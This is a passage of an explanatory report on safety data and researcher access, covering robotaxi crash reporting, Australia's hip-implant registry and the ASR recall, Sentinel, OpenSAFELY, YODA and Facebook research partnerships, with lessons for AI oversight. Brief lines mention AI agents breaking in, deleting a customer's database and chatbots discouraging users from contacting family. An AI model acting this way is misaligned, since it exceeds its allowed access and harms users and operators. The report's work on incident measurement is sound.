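Sixty-four of Waymo's 89 crashes happened with no human driver supervising, over about 50 million miles. That is roughly 1.3 crashes per million miles, 68% below the human rate, which implies a human rate of about 4. Cruise's 50 crashes can't be compared this way without its mileage. Its rate would be 5 per million miles, worse than human drivers, if it had driven 10 million miles, but 1 per million, better than Waymo, if it had driven 50 million.

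The 68% figure varied by city. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where it had driven relatively little. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported two other limits to the comparison. During the study period, Waymo's cars did not use freeways, where 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen. They also often travel empty, so fewer people are in them to be injured.

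In April 2026, before the study appeared, IIHS (2026) asked NHTSA to require every company to report its monthly mileage by location. It also asked for one up-to-date record per crash and an end to redacting entire written accounts. NHTSA declined to change the order. The agency regards the order as an early-warning system for finding defects rather than a way to compare companies, and says it can ask for mileage when it investigates. It plans to make the order a permanent regulation, which may reopen the question. NHTSA has withdrawn its proposal for a separate voluntary safety and transparency programme for automated vehicles, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026).

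NHTSA's position makes some sense, because a single crash can reveal faulty brakes however far the fleet has driven. But if reports double in a year, the agency needs mileage to tell whether the software has got worse or the company has put twice as many cars on the road. Reporting mileage also seems to add little work. NHTSA expects companies to spend about 19,200 hours a year on crash reports, and a company that runs a taxi fleet presumably knows how far its cars drive.

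### What Waymo publishes

Waymo's own figures are more recent and cover far more driving than the IIHS study. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Its rate was 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for humans, or about 182 crashes in total against an expected total of about 1,023 for human drivers.

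The human rate depends on several choices. Waymo leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that never reach the police. This adjustment is reasonable, since people do leave minor injuries unreported, but the 32% is a national estimate and may be wrong for a particular city. Without the adjustment, the human rate would fall to about 2.56 and Waymo's advantage would shrink to about 74%.

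Outsiders can check a good deal of this. Waymo takes its crash data from the public federal reports and publishes a file showing how it classified each crash, along with files giving its mileage by city and by smaller area. Waymo (2025) also supplies the exact dates and locations of crashes, which NHTSA removes from its own files. A critic who thinks Waymo has compared itself with the wrong human drivers can redo the calculation.

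Nobody outside Waymo can check the mileage in the same way. The IIHS study also relied on Waymo's figure, so it is independent on the crashes and the human comparison but not on the distance driven. Mileage by area is also used to weight the human crash rate, so a mistake there could affect both sides of the comparison. Still, Waymo's injury crash rate would equal the human rate only if its cars had driven about 48 million miles, less than a fifth of what it reports. An error that large is hard to believe, but a much smaller one could matter in a close comparison, such as one between two robotaxi companies or two versions of the same software.

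Publishing mileage is also voluntary. Waymo could stop if its results became unfavorable, and a company with a poor safety record has little reason to start.

### What would work for AI

Researchers could recruit a panel of AI users much as SHRP 2 recruited drivers. They might pay a few thousand people to install software that records their use of every AI product for a year. OpenAI and Anthropic would have no say over who took part or what the researchers published. Donated chat histories are similar, but donors can delete conversations before sharing them. Researchers could also measure participants' loneliness or health at the start and every few months, much as SHRP 2 tested drivers' eyesight. Participants could still use another device for anything they wanted to hide, whereas drivers in SHRP 2 could less easily switch cars.

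Researchers could also use the two-by-two table to study chatbots. Conversations from the week before a user had a mental health crisis would replace the crash clips, and conversations from ordinary weeks would be the baseline. Instead of phone use, researchers could look for, for example, a chatbot discouraging the user from talking to family. SHRP 2's levels of access would also suit the results, with counts on a website, coded extracts under licence, and the text of conversations in a secure environment.

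A panel of this size would be too small to study rare harms. SHRP 2 recorded 1,541 crashes among about 3,500 drivers because minor crashes are common. If a harm affected one AI user in 10,000 each year, a year-long panel of 3,500 would probably contain no cases. The AI companies' own records would be far more useful for studying such harms.

Crashes are also much easier to recognise than harmful conversations. A crash causes a jolt in the sensor data and is usually visible on the video. Even so, the IIHS researchers had to make hundreds of judgments about which crashes were serious enough to count. Advice to stop taking a medicine may look sensible in a chat log and cause harm weeks later, and two careful readers may disagree about whether it was bad advice. Even a reliable rate of bad advice from a chatbot would be hard to compare with anything, because no equivalent of police records shows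 how often friends, websites or doctors give equally bad advice.

Incident reports from AI companies, such as Anthropic's account of its models' three break-ins, lack totals of use, just as the federal crash reports lack total mileage. A regulator could require monthly totals of use for each model and type of account, much as IIHS wants monthly mileage for each location. It would have to choose the unit carefully because tasks, unlike miles, vary in length. One may take an agent a minute and another a whole day, so a company could lower its reported incident rate by splitting long tasks into short ones. The regulator would also need to know how closely each company monitors its agents, since a company that looks harder for misbehaviour would tend to report more of it even if its agents were no worse.

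## Clinical registries and health data that researchers query in place

A clinical registry holds a standard record for every patient with a given condition, procedure or device, and its staff add to it over time. Hospitals report hip replacements that go well as well as those that go badly, so a hip replacement registry has the denominator needed to calculate a failure rate, which the federal crash reports for driverless cars lack.

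Most health records never enter a registry. Insurers, hospitals and family doctors hold them, and they are too sensitive to share freely. Two systems, Sentinel in the United States and OpenSAFELY in England, run researchers' queries where the records are stored and return only the results.

### The Australian registry and the ASR hip

Australia's joint-replacement registry began collecting data in September 1999. For each operation, hospital staff fill in a form recording the patient, the side of the body, the surgeon and the exact parts used. If a surgeon later removes or replaces any of those parts (a revision), the hospital sends another form, which the registry matches to the first.

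Surgeons take part in the registry voluntarily, and almost all do. According to *Outcome of primary resurfacing hip replacement*, every hospital that replaces joints contributes, and the registry compares its records with separate health department data to find unreported operations.

In 2003 DePuy, a division of Johnson & Johnson, introduced an artificial hip called the ASR in Australia. The first version was a resurfacing hip, which caps the worn end of the thigh bone instead of replacing it. A conventional version followed in 2004. Both had metal surfaces that moved against each other.

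The Australian Orthopaedic Association National Joint Replacement Registry's *Annual Report* (2007) covers operations up to the end of 2006. The table below gives its figures for the ASR resurfacing hip and the most widely used alternative, the BHR. The last row is the total minus the ASR. A hip-year is one implanted hip followed for one year.

| Resurfacing hip | Implanted | Revised | Share revised | Hip-years | Revisions per 100 hip-years |
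|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR | 753 | 31 | 4.1% | 1,042 | 3.0 |
| BHR | 6,773 | 166 | 2.5% | 19,585 | 0.8 |
| All except ASR | 8,190 | 216 | 2.6% | 21,919 | 1.0 |

The share of ASRs that had been revised was about 1.7 times the share of BHRs. This understates the difference, because surgeons had only recently started using the ASR and the BHRs had had about twice as long to fail. The average ASR had been in place for about 17 months and the average BHR for nearly three years. Dividing revisions by hip-years, the total time the implants had been in place, allows for this and gives the ASR a failure rate about 3.5 times that of the BHR.

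But this second figure overstates how much worse the ASR was, because resurfacing hips fail at the highest rate in the first year. Surgeons revised 1.6% of BHRs within a year of the operation and only another 0.4% in the year after that. Much of the registry's follow-up of ASR hips covered that first year, so the ASR would have had a high revision rate per hip-year even if it had been as good as the BHR.

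The two implants can be compared fairly only at the same time after surgery. After one year, the revision rate was 4.0% for the ASR and 1.6% for the BHR. After two years, it was 5.2% for the ASR and 2.0% for the BHR.

The registry sums up such comparisons in a hazard ratio, which estimates how much more likely one implant is than another to need revision at the same point after surgery. The calculation adjusts for patients' age and sex. Otherwise, an implant that surgeons used more in women would look worse than it was, because resurfacing failed more often in women. Among resurfacing patients with osteoarthritis, excluding infections, 7.0% of women and 2.5% of men needed a revision within five years.

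The ASR's hazard ratio, compared with all other resurfacing hips, was 2.18 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 3.2). Because there were only 31 revisions, the data gave fairly strong evidence that the ASR was worse than the other hips but left the size of the difference uncertain.

### From warning to recall

*What is happening with hip replacement?* (Graves, 2011), by the registry's director, reports that the registry first published concerns about the ASR resurfacing hip in 2006. In 2007 it named the hip as an outlier, meaning that its revision rate was more than twice that of all other resurfacing hips combined and that the difference was statistically significant. It named both versions of the ASR as outliers in 2008 and 2009. DePuy withdrew them from Australia in December 2009 and from the rest of the world in August 2010, after receiving further information from the registry for England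 and Wales.

By then about 93,000 people worldwide had an ASR hip. Only about 5,600 of them, or 6%, were Australian, but Australia recorded nearly every operation and found the problem before much larger countries did. It was also the first country where the product was recalled. The registry for England and Wales first reported high revision rates in 2009, according to *Framing the failure of medical implants*.

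Later results confirmed the warning. After five years, surgeons had revised 10.9% of ASR resurfacing hips in Australia and 4% of other resurfacing hips, according to figures quoted in *Assessment of Patients with a DePuy ASR Metal-on-Metal Hip Replacement*.

Graves, who ran the registry and so had reason to think well of it, credits it with greatly reducing use of the ASR in Australia. The registry's figures only partly support this. Surgeons implanted 546 ASR resurfacing hips in 2005 and 2006, and only 414 in the next three years, but they also implanted well over 2,000 of the conventional version after 2006. The conventional version, which the registry did not name until 2008, turned out to be the worse of the two, with 13.6% revised at six years against 11.1% for the resurfacing hip. The registry could not have warned surgeons much sooner, because a hip has to be in patients for a while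 before it can fail.

Acting sooner also causes more false alarms. In 2006 the registry flagged the combination of the Esop stem and the Atlas cup after only 81 operations. Its apparent risk of revision was nearly three times normal. Over the next year surgeons reported 37 more operations and no more revisions, and the difference was no longer significant. To limit such mistakes, registry staff investigate whatever the computer flags and then discuss it with a panel of surgeons.

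The registry also had to decide what counted as one product. In 2007 it found that three hips sold under the Cormet name, taken together, were no worse than other resurfacing hips. When it separated them, one had three times the usual risk of revision. A newer variant's few early failures had masked that risk in the combined result. AI companies also release new versions of a model under a familiar name, so a single failure rate for "ChatGPT" could mask a bad version.

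Revision is a narrow measure of failure. If a patient is in constant pain but too frail for another operation, the registry counts her hip as a success. The figures also don't show why an implant fails. In 2011, after the worldwide recall, Graves wrote that it was still unclear why the ASR had such a high revision rate.

### Who pays, and what manufacturers see

The Australian government has funded the registry from the start, and a 2009 law secured its future funding. The surgeons' professional association runs the registry and holds the data, so it did not need DePuy's agreement to publish the ASR's results.

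Anyone, including manufacturers, can read the annual report. Manufacturers, surgeons, universities and governments can also request analyses that the report does not contain, which registry staff review before releasing. Surgeons can compare their own results with the national average. The law protects the registry's information from subpoena, so surgeons can report a failure with less worry that the form will be used in court.

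Australia's medical regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), follows up on the registry's findings and can order a recall, which the registry cannot. In one letter, the TGA told the manufacturer ESKA that it was reviewing implants the registry had identified, including one of ESKA's hip stems.

Without a registry, regulators may have to rely on the manufacturer. RAPS's *Experts call for data transparency with recalled medical devices* describes defibrillators that doctors kept implanting while they were under the most serious class of US recall. According to a *New England Journal of Medicine* article it cites, the decision to allow this rested mainly on the manufacturer's own analysis. Outsiders could not easily check whether that analysis was right.

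Reports from doctors and patients are another source of warnings. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports of suspected side effects in a database called FAERS. These reports can suggest that a drug causes a problem, but they can't show how often it does. *Reporting signals of selected extrapyramidal adverse events with four newer second-generation antipsychotics* lists the drawbacks: many cases go unreported, publicity can prompt a rush of reports, and nobody knows how many people took the drug.

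### Sentinel

A 2007 law required the FDA to look for drug risks instead of waiting for reports, so the FDA built Sentinel, which reached full scale in 2016. The insurers and health systems that take part, known as data partners, each keep their own records.

FDA's *Update on Facilitation of Public and Sponsor Access* explains how a study runs. Each partner first converts its records into a common format, so that a prescription or a hospital stay looks the same everywhere. A central team, the Sentinel Operations Center, writes one program and sends it to all the partners. They run it on their own computers and send back results that don't identify anyone, and the Center combines them.

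Suppose the FDA wants to know how often people taking a new drug develop a serious infection. One insurer reports 30 infections over 20,000 patient-years and another reports 12 over 10,000. The FDA can add these to get 42 infections over 30,000 patient-years, or 1.4 per 1,000, without either insurer revealing a patient's record to the FDA or to the other insurer.

The Sentinel Initiative (2025) reports that partners are adding new data on 138.7 million people. The database contains 541.5 million patient identifiers, far more than the population of the United States, because people who change insurer can receive a new one. These new identifiers make it hard to follow anyone for long. About 405 million identifiers have at least a day of both medical and drug coverage. They cover 1.5 billion person-years in total, an average of less than four years each, so researchers could easily miss a drug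 that causes cancer after ten years.

The Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System* (2025) lists 86 studies from 2022 to 2024, which contributed to one product withdrawal and four changes to drug labels. For 17 of the studies, the FDA concluded that it didn't need to act. One of the label changes began with a published report of a baby whose blood sugar fell dangerously low while taking nadolol, a beta-blocker. The FDA used Sentinel to find out how many children took beta-blockers and how often their blood sugar fell dangerously low, then approved new warnings.

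Sentinel relies mainly on insurance claims, which show that a patient had a blood test but often not the result. The FDA has judged Sentinel's main system unable to answer more than half of the safety questions the agency considered between 2016 and 2024, mostly because of gaps like this. The agency is now adding medical records to fill some of them.

Sentinel gives independent researchers little direct access, despite its size. The FDA has no direct access to the partners' records, so it cannot grant access to others. Drug companies and other outside sponsors can apply to a programme called IMEDS, run by the Reagan-Udall Foundation, which supports the FDA. The foundation says that IMEDS covers ten of the partners and that IMEDS staff first check that a question concerns public health and that the data can answer it.

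Outsiders can, however, see much of what the FDA does with Sentinel. The Sentinel Operations Center says it posted results from 221 analyses between 2022 and 2024, along with 39 code packages. A university with its own patient records can convert them to the common format, run the same code and see whether it gets a similar answer.

### OpenSAFELY

OpenSAFELY gives outside researchers a larger role. The University of Oxford and the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine developed it early in the COVID-19 pandemic to study patient records held by England's general practitioners (GPs). These cover almost the whole population, because nearly everyone registers with a GP. The records stay in the secure systems of the companies that supply GPs' software.

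OpenSAFELY lets researchers analyze patients' records without browsing them. A researcher writes her code using dummy data, made-up records with the same structure as the real ones. When the code works, she submits it, and the system runs it on the real records, from which names and other direct identifiers have been removed. Trained staff then check the output for anything that might identify a patient, such as a very small count, and she receives only the tables and charts that pass. Some outside researchers took a similar approach in Anthropic's 2026 pilot, testing their questions on public chats before the company ran them on private ones.

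OpenSAFELY also publishes a log of every run, with the code. This discourages researchers from straying outside their approved project, since anyone can see if they do. The log also helps with selective reporting, a common problem in statistics. If a researcher tries twenty versions of an analysis and reports only the one with a striking result, readers of her paper would not normally know about the other nineteen, but here they can find them in the log.

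This openness won the support of the doctors whose patients' records were involved. Pulse, a magazine for GPs, quotes the British Medical Association's GP committee: "There is a level of transparency with OpenSAFELY not seen elsewhere". The committee also valued that the GP records stayed where they were. OpenSAFELY (2025) reported that NHS England, which runs the health service, had approved 200 COVID-19 projects by late 2025, and that these had produced more than 90 papers.

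The system already worked for COVID-19 research, but extending it to other diseases has been much slower. NHS England dates the commitment to extend it to November 2023, but did not write to GP practices about this until June 2025. The government then had to issue a legal direction, and in *Expansion of the OpenSAFELY secure COVID-19 research platform* (2025), NHS England asked each practice to instruct its software supplier to make the data available. In February 2026, more than two years after the commitment, the Bennett Institute's *OpenSAFELY news* (2026) announced that researchers could apply to study any condition.

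By January 2026, more than 80% of practices had agreed to take part in the wider service, according to OpenSAFELY (2026). The others may differ from those that agreed, perhaps because they are short of staff, and a study that leaves them out could miss patients who are getting worse care.

Researchers also need approval from the organisation that controls the data. In the first round of applications, which closed on 30 April 2026, the Bennett Institute, the Oxford group behind OpenSAFELY, checked that applications were complete and feasible. NHS England then chose which to approve. It also introduced a charge of £25,000 (OpenSAFELY, 2026), which a drug company can afford more easily than a doctoral student can. NHS England has a stake in some of the results, since a study might find that one of its services does not work. The published log would record what an approved researcher did, but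 not any potentially embarrassing studies that NHS England had rejected.

The wider service is still a pilot. Its legal basis ends on 31 March 2027 unless the government extends it, according to NHS England's *NHS OpenSAFELY Data Analytics Service Pilot Directions 2025* (2025).

### Letting someone else decide who gets access

Drug companies have a stronger form of the same conflict of interest. They hold detailed results from clinical trials of their own products, and other researchers might use these to show that a drug works less well than the company said. In 2014 Johnson & Johnson, the owner of DePuy, gave the Yale University Open Data Access (YODA) Project authority to decide who could use its trial data.

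Under the agreement, YODA reviews every request and makes the final decision, so Johnson & Johnson can't refuse a researcher because it dislikes her question or her earlier papers. CenterWatch's *Janssen R&D launches novel trial data sharing agreement* reports that no company had previously let a completely independent body review and decide all requests for its clinical data.

According to the Future of Privacy Forum (2023), YODA's staff help researchers clarify weak proposals. Approved researchers then analyse individual patients' trial records in a secure environment, much as researchers do with SHRP 2's videos of drivers' faces. Johnson & Johnson bears considerable costs for this.

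YODA seems to turn down few requests. Applied Clinical Trials' *J&J Propels Data Clinical Trial Data Sharing* reports an early count in which YODA had approved 63 of 73 proposals, six had been closed or withdrawn, and the rest were still under review. Johnson & Johnson's *Ten years of YODA* (2024) reports 433 approved proposals and 154 publications over the first decade. That is about one publication for every three approvals, though some approved projects were recent and may have produced papers since. It gives no number for refusals, so the approval rate for the whole period is unclear.

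One would expect a high approval rate if staff help people fix their proposals and unserious applicants don't apply. The high rate also suggests that Johnson & Johnson had little to fear from giving up its veto, and the company was celebrating the arrangement ten years later.

YODA's independence is limited because it can only share data that exist in usable form. The project publishes a list of trials it cannot release, so researchers at least know what is missing. A trial may be on the list because it is unfinished, a regulator has yet to approve the drug, or nobody has digitised old paper records. More than 500 trials are available, according to the Yale School of Public Health's *Yale University Open Data Access (YODA)*, including some that YODA first listed as unavailable.

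An AI company could appoint a similar body without a law requiring it. The body's job would be harder than YODA's because chat logs grow every day and their contents are unpredictable, whereas a clinical trial has a fixed number of patients, who agreed to take part in research, and measurements chosen in advance. The company would also have to publish a catalogue of its data so that researchers know what to request.

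### What AI lacks

The technical part of Sentinel would transfer fairly easily to AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could agree on a common format, run the same program on their own logs and return the totals, without having to show each other any conversations. This would make their usage reports much easier to compare.

AI companies would find it harder than hospitals to agree on what to count. A revision is an operation with a date, so two hospitals will rarely disagree about whether one took place. "Unhealthy reliance on a chatbot" has no agreed definition. One company might count users who say they have nobody else to talk to, while another counts only those who cancel plans to keep chatting. The first would report far more cases even if its product were safer. Some failures of AI agents, such as deleting a customer's database, are easier to define, so a registry of AI incidents might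 sensibly begin with those.

AI companies rarely learn what happened to a user after a conversation, because no one reports outcomes to them the way a hospital that repairs a failed hip reports it to a registry. OpenAI also loses track of a user who moves from ChatGPT to Claude, much as Sentinel loses track of patients who change insurers. Researchers could fill the gap by linking people's chat histories to their medical records, but this would require users' consent and create a file far more revealing than either source alone.

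Nobody has a professional duty to report harm from AI. Australian surgeons report their failures because their profession expects it and because the registry would probably detect missing reports. When a psychiatrist admits a patient who has spent months confiding in a chatbot, no form includes a question about the chatbot use.

Hospitals could change that without any AI company's permission. If psychiatric wards asked every new patient about chatbot use, they would soon have a standard set of cases. Researchers would still need a baseline, as in the driving studies. A survey could provide a rough one for chatbot use in general, but researchers would need the company's figures for anything more specific, such as how many people talk to a particular model for hours every night.

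## Facebook's research partnerships before regulation

Facebook ran two large research partnerships with academics before any law required it to. In the first, Social Science One, it released statistics about the links people shared. In the second, academics designed experiments on users during the 2020 US election, and company staff ran them. Facebook, whose parent company was renamed Meta in 2021, also offered simpler research tools to many more people and later closed the best known of them.

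### Social Science One

Facebook promised the data in 2018, after the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the personal data of millions of Facebook users. Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford set up Social Science One to choose the researchers. Facebook had no say over who got access, as with YODA and Johnson & Johnson's trial data. It also could not vet papers before publication.

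King and Persily write in *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset now Available for Academic Research* that they expected the work to take about two months. It took twenty, most of which they spent negotiating with Facebook over privacy law and getting its departments to agree. Facebook sometimes argued that EU privacy law and its settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission barred researchers from analysing data on individuals, even without names. King and Persily disagreed, but acknowledged that Facebook was the one that had had to pay a $5 billion fine.

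Facebook made a first release in September 2019, just before a deadline after which the project would have ended, according to Poynter (2019). It covered about 32 million links but, according to Social Science One, showed only how often people had shared them publicly. The full version followed in early 2020, with 38 million links and more than 10 trillion numbers. It included how many people had seen each link, which no internet company had given academics before. Messing (2020), whose team at Facebook built the dataset, notes in *Facebook Condor URLs Data Release* that it broke the figures down by month, country, age and gender, among other things. Nayak (2020) states in *New privacy-protected Facebook data for independent research* that 60 researchers at 30 universities received the data.

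### How noise protects a count

Facebook released the data under differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a published result can reveal about any one person. The company added a random number to each count before releasing it.

The standard definition compares two datasets, D and D′, that differ only in one person's data. M is the procedure that turns a dataset into a published result, and S is any set of possible results. The procedure is differentially private if, for every such pair and every S,

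Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

The number ε (epsilon) sets how well each person is protected, and a smaller ε gives stronger protection. If ε is 0.02, e^ε is about 1.02, so including one person can raise or lower the probability of any result by only about 2%. Someone who sees the result learns almost nothing about whether that person clicked on the link.

For a count to which each person adds at most one, a common method is to draw the noise from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric with a sharp peak at zero. Its spread is 1/ε, or 50 in this example, and 95% of draws fall between −150 and +150. These values are illustrative and are not the ones Facebook used.

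| True count | Published count, 95% of the time | Largest error in that range |
|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 39,850 to 40,150 | 0.4% |
| 40 | −110 to 190 | 375% |

The noise is equally large in both rows because one person changes either count by one. It barely affects the count of 40,000, but for the count of 40, there is a 45% chance that the published number will be negative or more than double the true count.

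Even popular links produce small counts once the data are broken down. If 40,000 views are spread over 1,000 combinations of month, country, age group and gender, the average combination has 40 views. Researchers can add the combinations back together so that the errors from the noise partly cancel out, but they can say little about older women in one small country in one month. Unlike a minimum group size, noise prevents anyone from recovering a hidden row exactly by subtracting the visible rows from the total.

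Evans and King (2022) warn in *Statistically Valid Inferences from Differentially Private Data Releases* that noise can also make a relationship between variables look weaker, stronger, or even reversed. They developed corrections that remove the bias but leave the estimates less certain. King and Persily liken the corrected data to a large sample of the original, but accept that some legitimate questions about small groups became impossible to answer.

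### The missing half of US users

Facebook also left out links with fewer than 100 public shares. Allen and Watts (2021), in *Research note*, found that fake news made up about 10% of clicks on links in the Facebook data in December 2018, but only 2.5% in a representative panel run by the research firm Nielsen. People are more likely to publicly share fake news than other links they see, so the cut-off removed a larger proportion of other links than of fake news.

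The data also omitted about half of Facebook's US users, those whose political leanings Facebook could not detect. Researchers could allow for the cut-off because they knew about it, but they did not know about this omission. Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino discovered it in 2021 by comparing the data with Facebook's public report on its most widely viewed content, according to Engadget. By then, researchers had been using the data for about two years, according to The New York Times' *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers*. Social Science One had shared the data with at least 110 people. Persily, who had stepped down as co-chair, called the error a fundamental breach of Facebook's promises in a press report reposted on Slashdot as *Facebook Admits It Sent Misinformation Researchers Flawed Data*. Facebook apologised and blamed a technical error.

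In their *Addendum*, Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) repeated the analysis on corrected data, and the fake-news share fell from 10% to 7%. The mistake had made Facebook look worse than it was, so it was probably not deliberate. Their main conclusion held, but the mistake could have badly distorted the results of a study comparing politically engaged people with everyone else.

King and Persily had planned to audit how researchers used the data, but no outsider could audit Facebook's data. Giglietto caught the error only because Facebook had published a second set of figures that should have matched the first. If an AI company accidentally dropped half its accounts from a usage report, readers who had only percentages would probably never find out.

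### Experiments during the 2020 election

The second partnership went well beyond statistics. Iyer (2023) reports in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* that Talia Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the outside team and chose 15 more academics. Meta paid for the research, but the academics took no money from the company. They had the final say over the analysis and the text, and they registered their plans before they had any data. Meta agreed that it could not block a result.

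*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) tested whether seeing fewer posts from people with similar politics would make users less hostile to the other side. The 23,377 participants had accepted an invitation shown at the top of their Facebook feeds. For three months from 24 September 2020, Meta moved posts from like-minded friends, groups and pages lower in the feeds of a randomly chosen half. These posts fell from 53.7% to 36.2% of what this group saw.

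Surveys showed no measurable change in eight political attitudes, including hostility to the other party and belief in false claims. The sample was large enough to rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, about the distance from the 50th to the 55th percentile.

Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, paid 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users to stay off the platform they were recruited from. About a quarter received $150 to stay off for the six weeks before the election, and the rest received $25 for one week. The six-week group took less part in politics, mainly online. Leaving Facebook also seemed to reduce people's knowledge of general news and may have made them less likely to believe misinformation. The effects on polarisation and turnout were close to zero.

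Other teams changed different parts of the feed. Showing posts in order of time led people to spend much less time on the platforms, and hiding reshared posts reduced how much political news they saw. Neither change detectably affected polarisation. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (2026) reports that removing political ads for six weeks had no detectable effect on polarisation or political knowledge. In *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026) removed posts from sources that repeatedly published misinformation and also found no effect on attitudes.

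Outsiders could have run a smaller version of the deactivation study, and some already had, but only Meta could rearrange the feeds of thousands of people inside its own apps. People were assigned feeds at random, so other differences between the groups should average out. Such differences remain a problem in the driving studies, where drivers who use their phones may be reckless in other ways too. An AI company could use the same design as the feed experiments to test whether a chatbot that encourages people to see their friends leaves them less lonely after three months.

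The results don't settle whether social media polarises people. Attitudes formed over decades may not shift in a few months, least of all during a bitter election. Participants were also unusual. Meta invited 10.6 million Facebook users to the deactivation study, and fewer than one in 500 ended up in the main analysis. The researchers gave more weight to under-represented groups, but this cannot fully correct for differences between people who are willing to give up Facebook for $150 and people who are not.

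### "Independence by permission"

Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison followed the project as its official observer. He spent more than 500 hours in meetings and conducted 41 interviews with Meta's researchers and the outside academics' team. He also interviewed research funders and independent experts. He found the research rigorous and trustworthy but did not want the project to become a model, because the academics had only "independence by permission". In *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, Hendrix (2023) interviewed him about his reasons.

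The academics never had the raw data on individual users. They could check code and watch Meta's researchers run it on a shared screen, but they would have had to go on Meta's payroll to get the data themselves. Meta could refuse a request on privacy or legal grounds. It also turned down proposals for new features that might reduce polarisation, so the team could test only changes such as removing or reordering posts.

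One team asked for network data, which shows who was connected to whom, and was told no. After the journal *Science* had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher said the team could have used network data, and that another team was working with a different kind. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was a misunderstanding. Former employees had told him that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything. A published catalogue of Meta's data would have helped the team know what to ask for.

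Meta also influenced which papers came out first. Its researchers recommended starting with the feed experiments, which they expected to show the smallest effects. These were the quickest to analyse, which was a good practical reason to start with them, but this order meant that the first headlines were mostly favourable to Meta. Nick Clegg, the company's head of global affairs, then said the papers added to evidence that its platforms alone do not cause harmful polarisation. Wagner thought this went beyond the findings, and pointed out that no serious researcher claims social media is the only cause.

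Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) describes the academics as fully independent. They were independent in their conclusions, but they depended on Meta for what they could test and which data they could use. Anthropic's outside partners in 2026 also depended on company staff to run their studies.

### Emergency changes to the feed

Around the election, Meta introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to reduce the spread of false claims about voter fraud. They affected ordinary feeds, which the experiments used as their comparison. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect using the links data from Social Science One. Starting in early November 2020, untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24%. The drop lasted until the following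 March, so it overlapped with roughly the last seven weeks of the thirteen-week feed experiments.

This matters most for the study of the time-ordered feed, which reported that Facebook's usual algorithm showed people 40.9% less untrustworthy content. At that rate, if 100 in every 10,000 posts in the time-ordered feed were untrustworthy, the algorithmic feed would have had 59. If the emergency changes had lowered the algorithmic feed's number by 24% throughout the study, the normal algorithm would have shown about 78, only 22% less than the time-ordered feed. The right correction is probably smaller, because the changes covered only part of the study period and the two studies defined untrustworthy content differently. The algorithm would still show less untrustworthy content than the time-ordered feed, but the difference would be smaller than the paper suggested.

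The original authors stood by their conclusions. They replied that they had compared the time-ordered feed with the algorithm in use at the time, and had warned in their paper that a different algorithm might give different results. Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation* reports that Meta said it had been open about the measures. Wagner told the editor of *Science* that Meta had announced the measures publicly but that the research team had not discussed them much.

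The defence is partly right, because random assignment still makes the two groups comparable. But readers can't learn from a general warning about other algorithms that the comparison feed changed halfway through. AI companies update their chatbots often, so a similar experiment on a chatbot would need a dated list of every change to the model and its safety filters.

Critics and the project's academics have also disagreed about who controlled the measurements. In *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, González-Bailón and Lazer (2025), two of those academics, reject the claim that Meta controlled how the team coded its variables. The critics' *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* objects to relying on a platform's own classifiers, which outsiders cannot reproduce. The academics chose the variables, but Nyhan and colleagues used Meta's software to estimate users' politics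 and identify political posts, and took their list of misinformation sources from Facebook.

Those tools can affect a study's findings. In Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues' study, untrustworthy sources supplied only 1.1% of what the median Facebook user saw. But a source counted as untrustworthy only if Meta's fact-checking partners had flagged it at least twice, as Marian-Andrei Rizoiu points out in UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026). He cites an estimate that misleading vaccine content the fact-checkers never flagged had 46 times the total impact of the content they did flag. Other researchers can download de-identified data from the project and repeat some of the analysis, but they can't rerun the experiments or replace Meta's classifiers with their own.

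### Closing the research tools

Most researchers had never belonged to either partnership. They relied on tools such as CrowdTangle, which let them track how public posts spread on Facebook and Instagram, and Twitter's free interface for academics, which let them download posts in bulk. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) reports that Twitter, now X, withdrew free access in 2023 and that Meta closed CrowdTangle the next year.

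*Comments on Ofcom's Call for Evidence on Researcher Access* (2025), from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, puts the cheapest replacement from X at $42,000 a month for 50 million posts. This comes to about half a million dollars a year, more than many research grants. Meta offers a successor to CrowdTangle, the Meta Content Library, but researchers have complained about the quality of its data and how long applications take. The centre, which Tucker co-directs, wants a way to audit the data that platforms supply. Bagchi and colleagues found in 2024 that Facebook had not updated the links data from Social Science One since 2022.

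Collecting data without the company's help proved risky too. NYU's Ad Observatory asked volunteers to install a browser extension that copied the political ads Facebook showed them. In the summer of 2021, Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts. *The Social Media Industry as a Commercial Determinant of Health* describes the removal, notes that Facebook does not allow such automated copying, and suggests that the threat of losing access discourages other research. Research that relies on users donating their data may therefore need legal protection.

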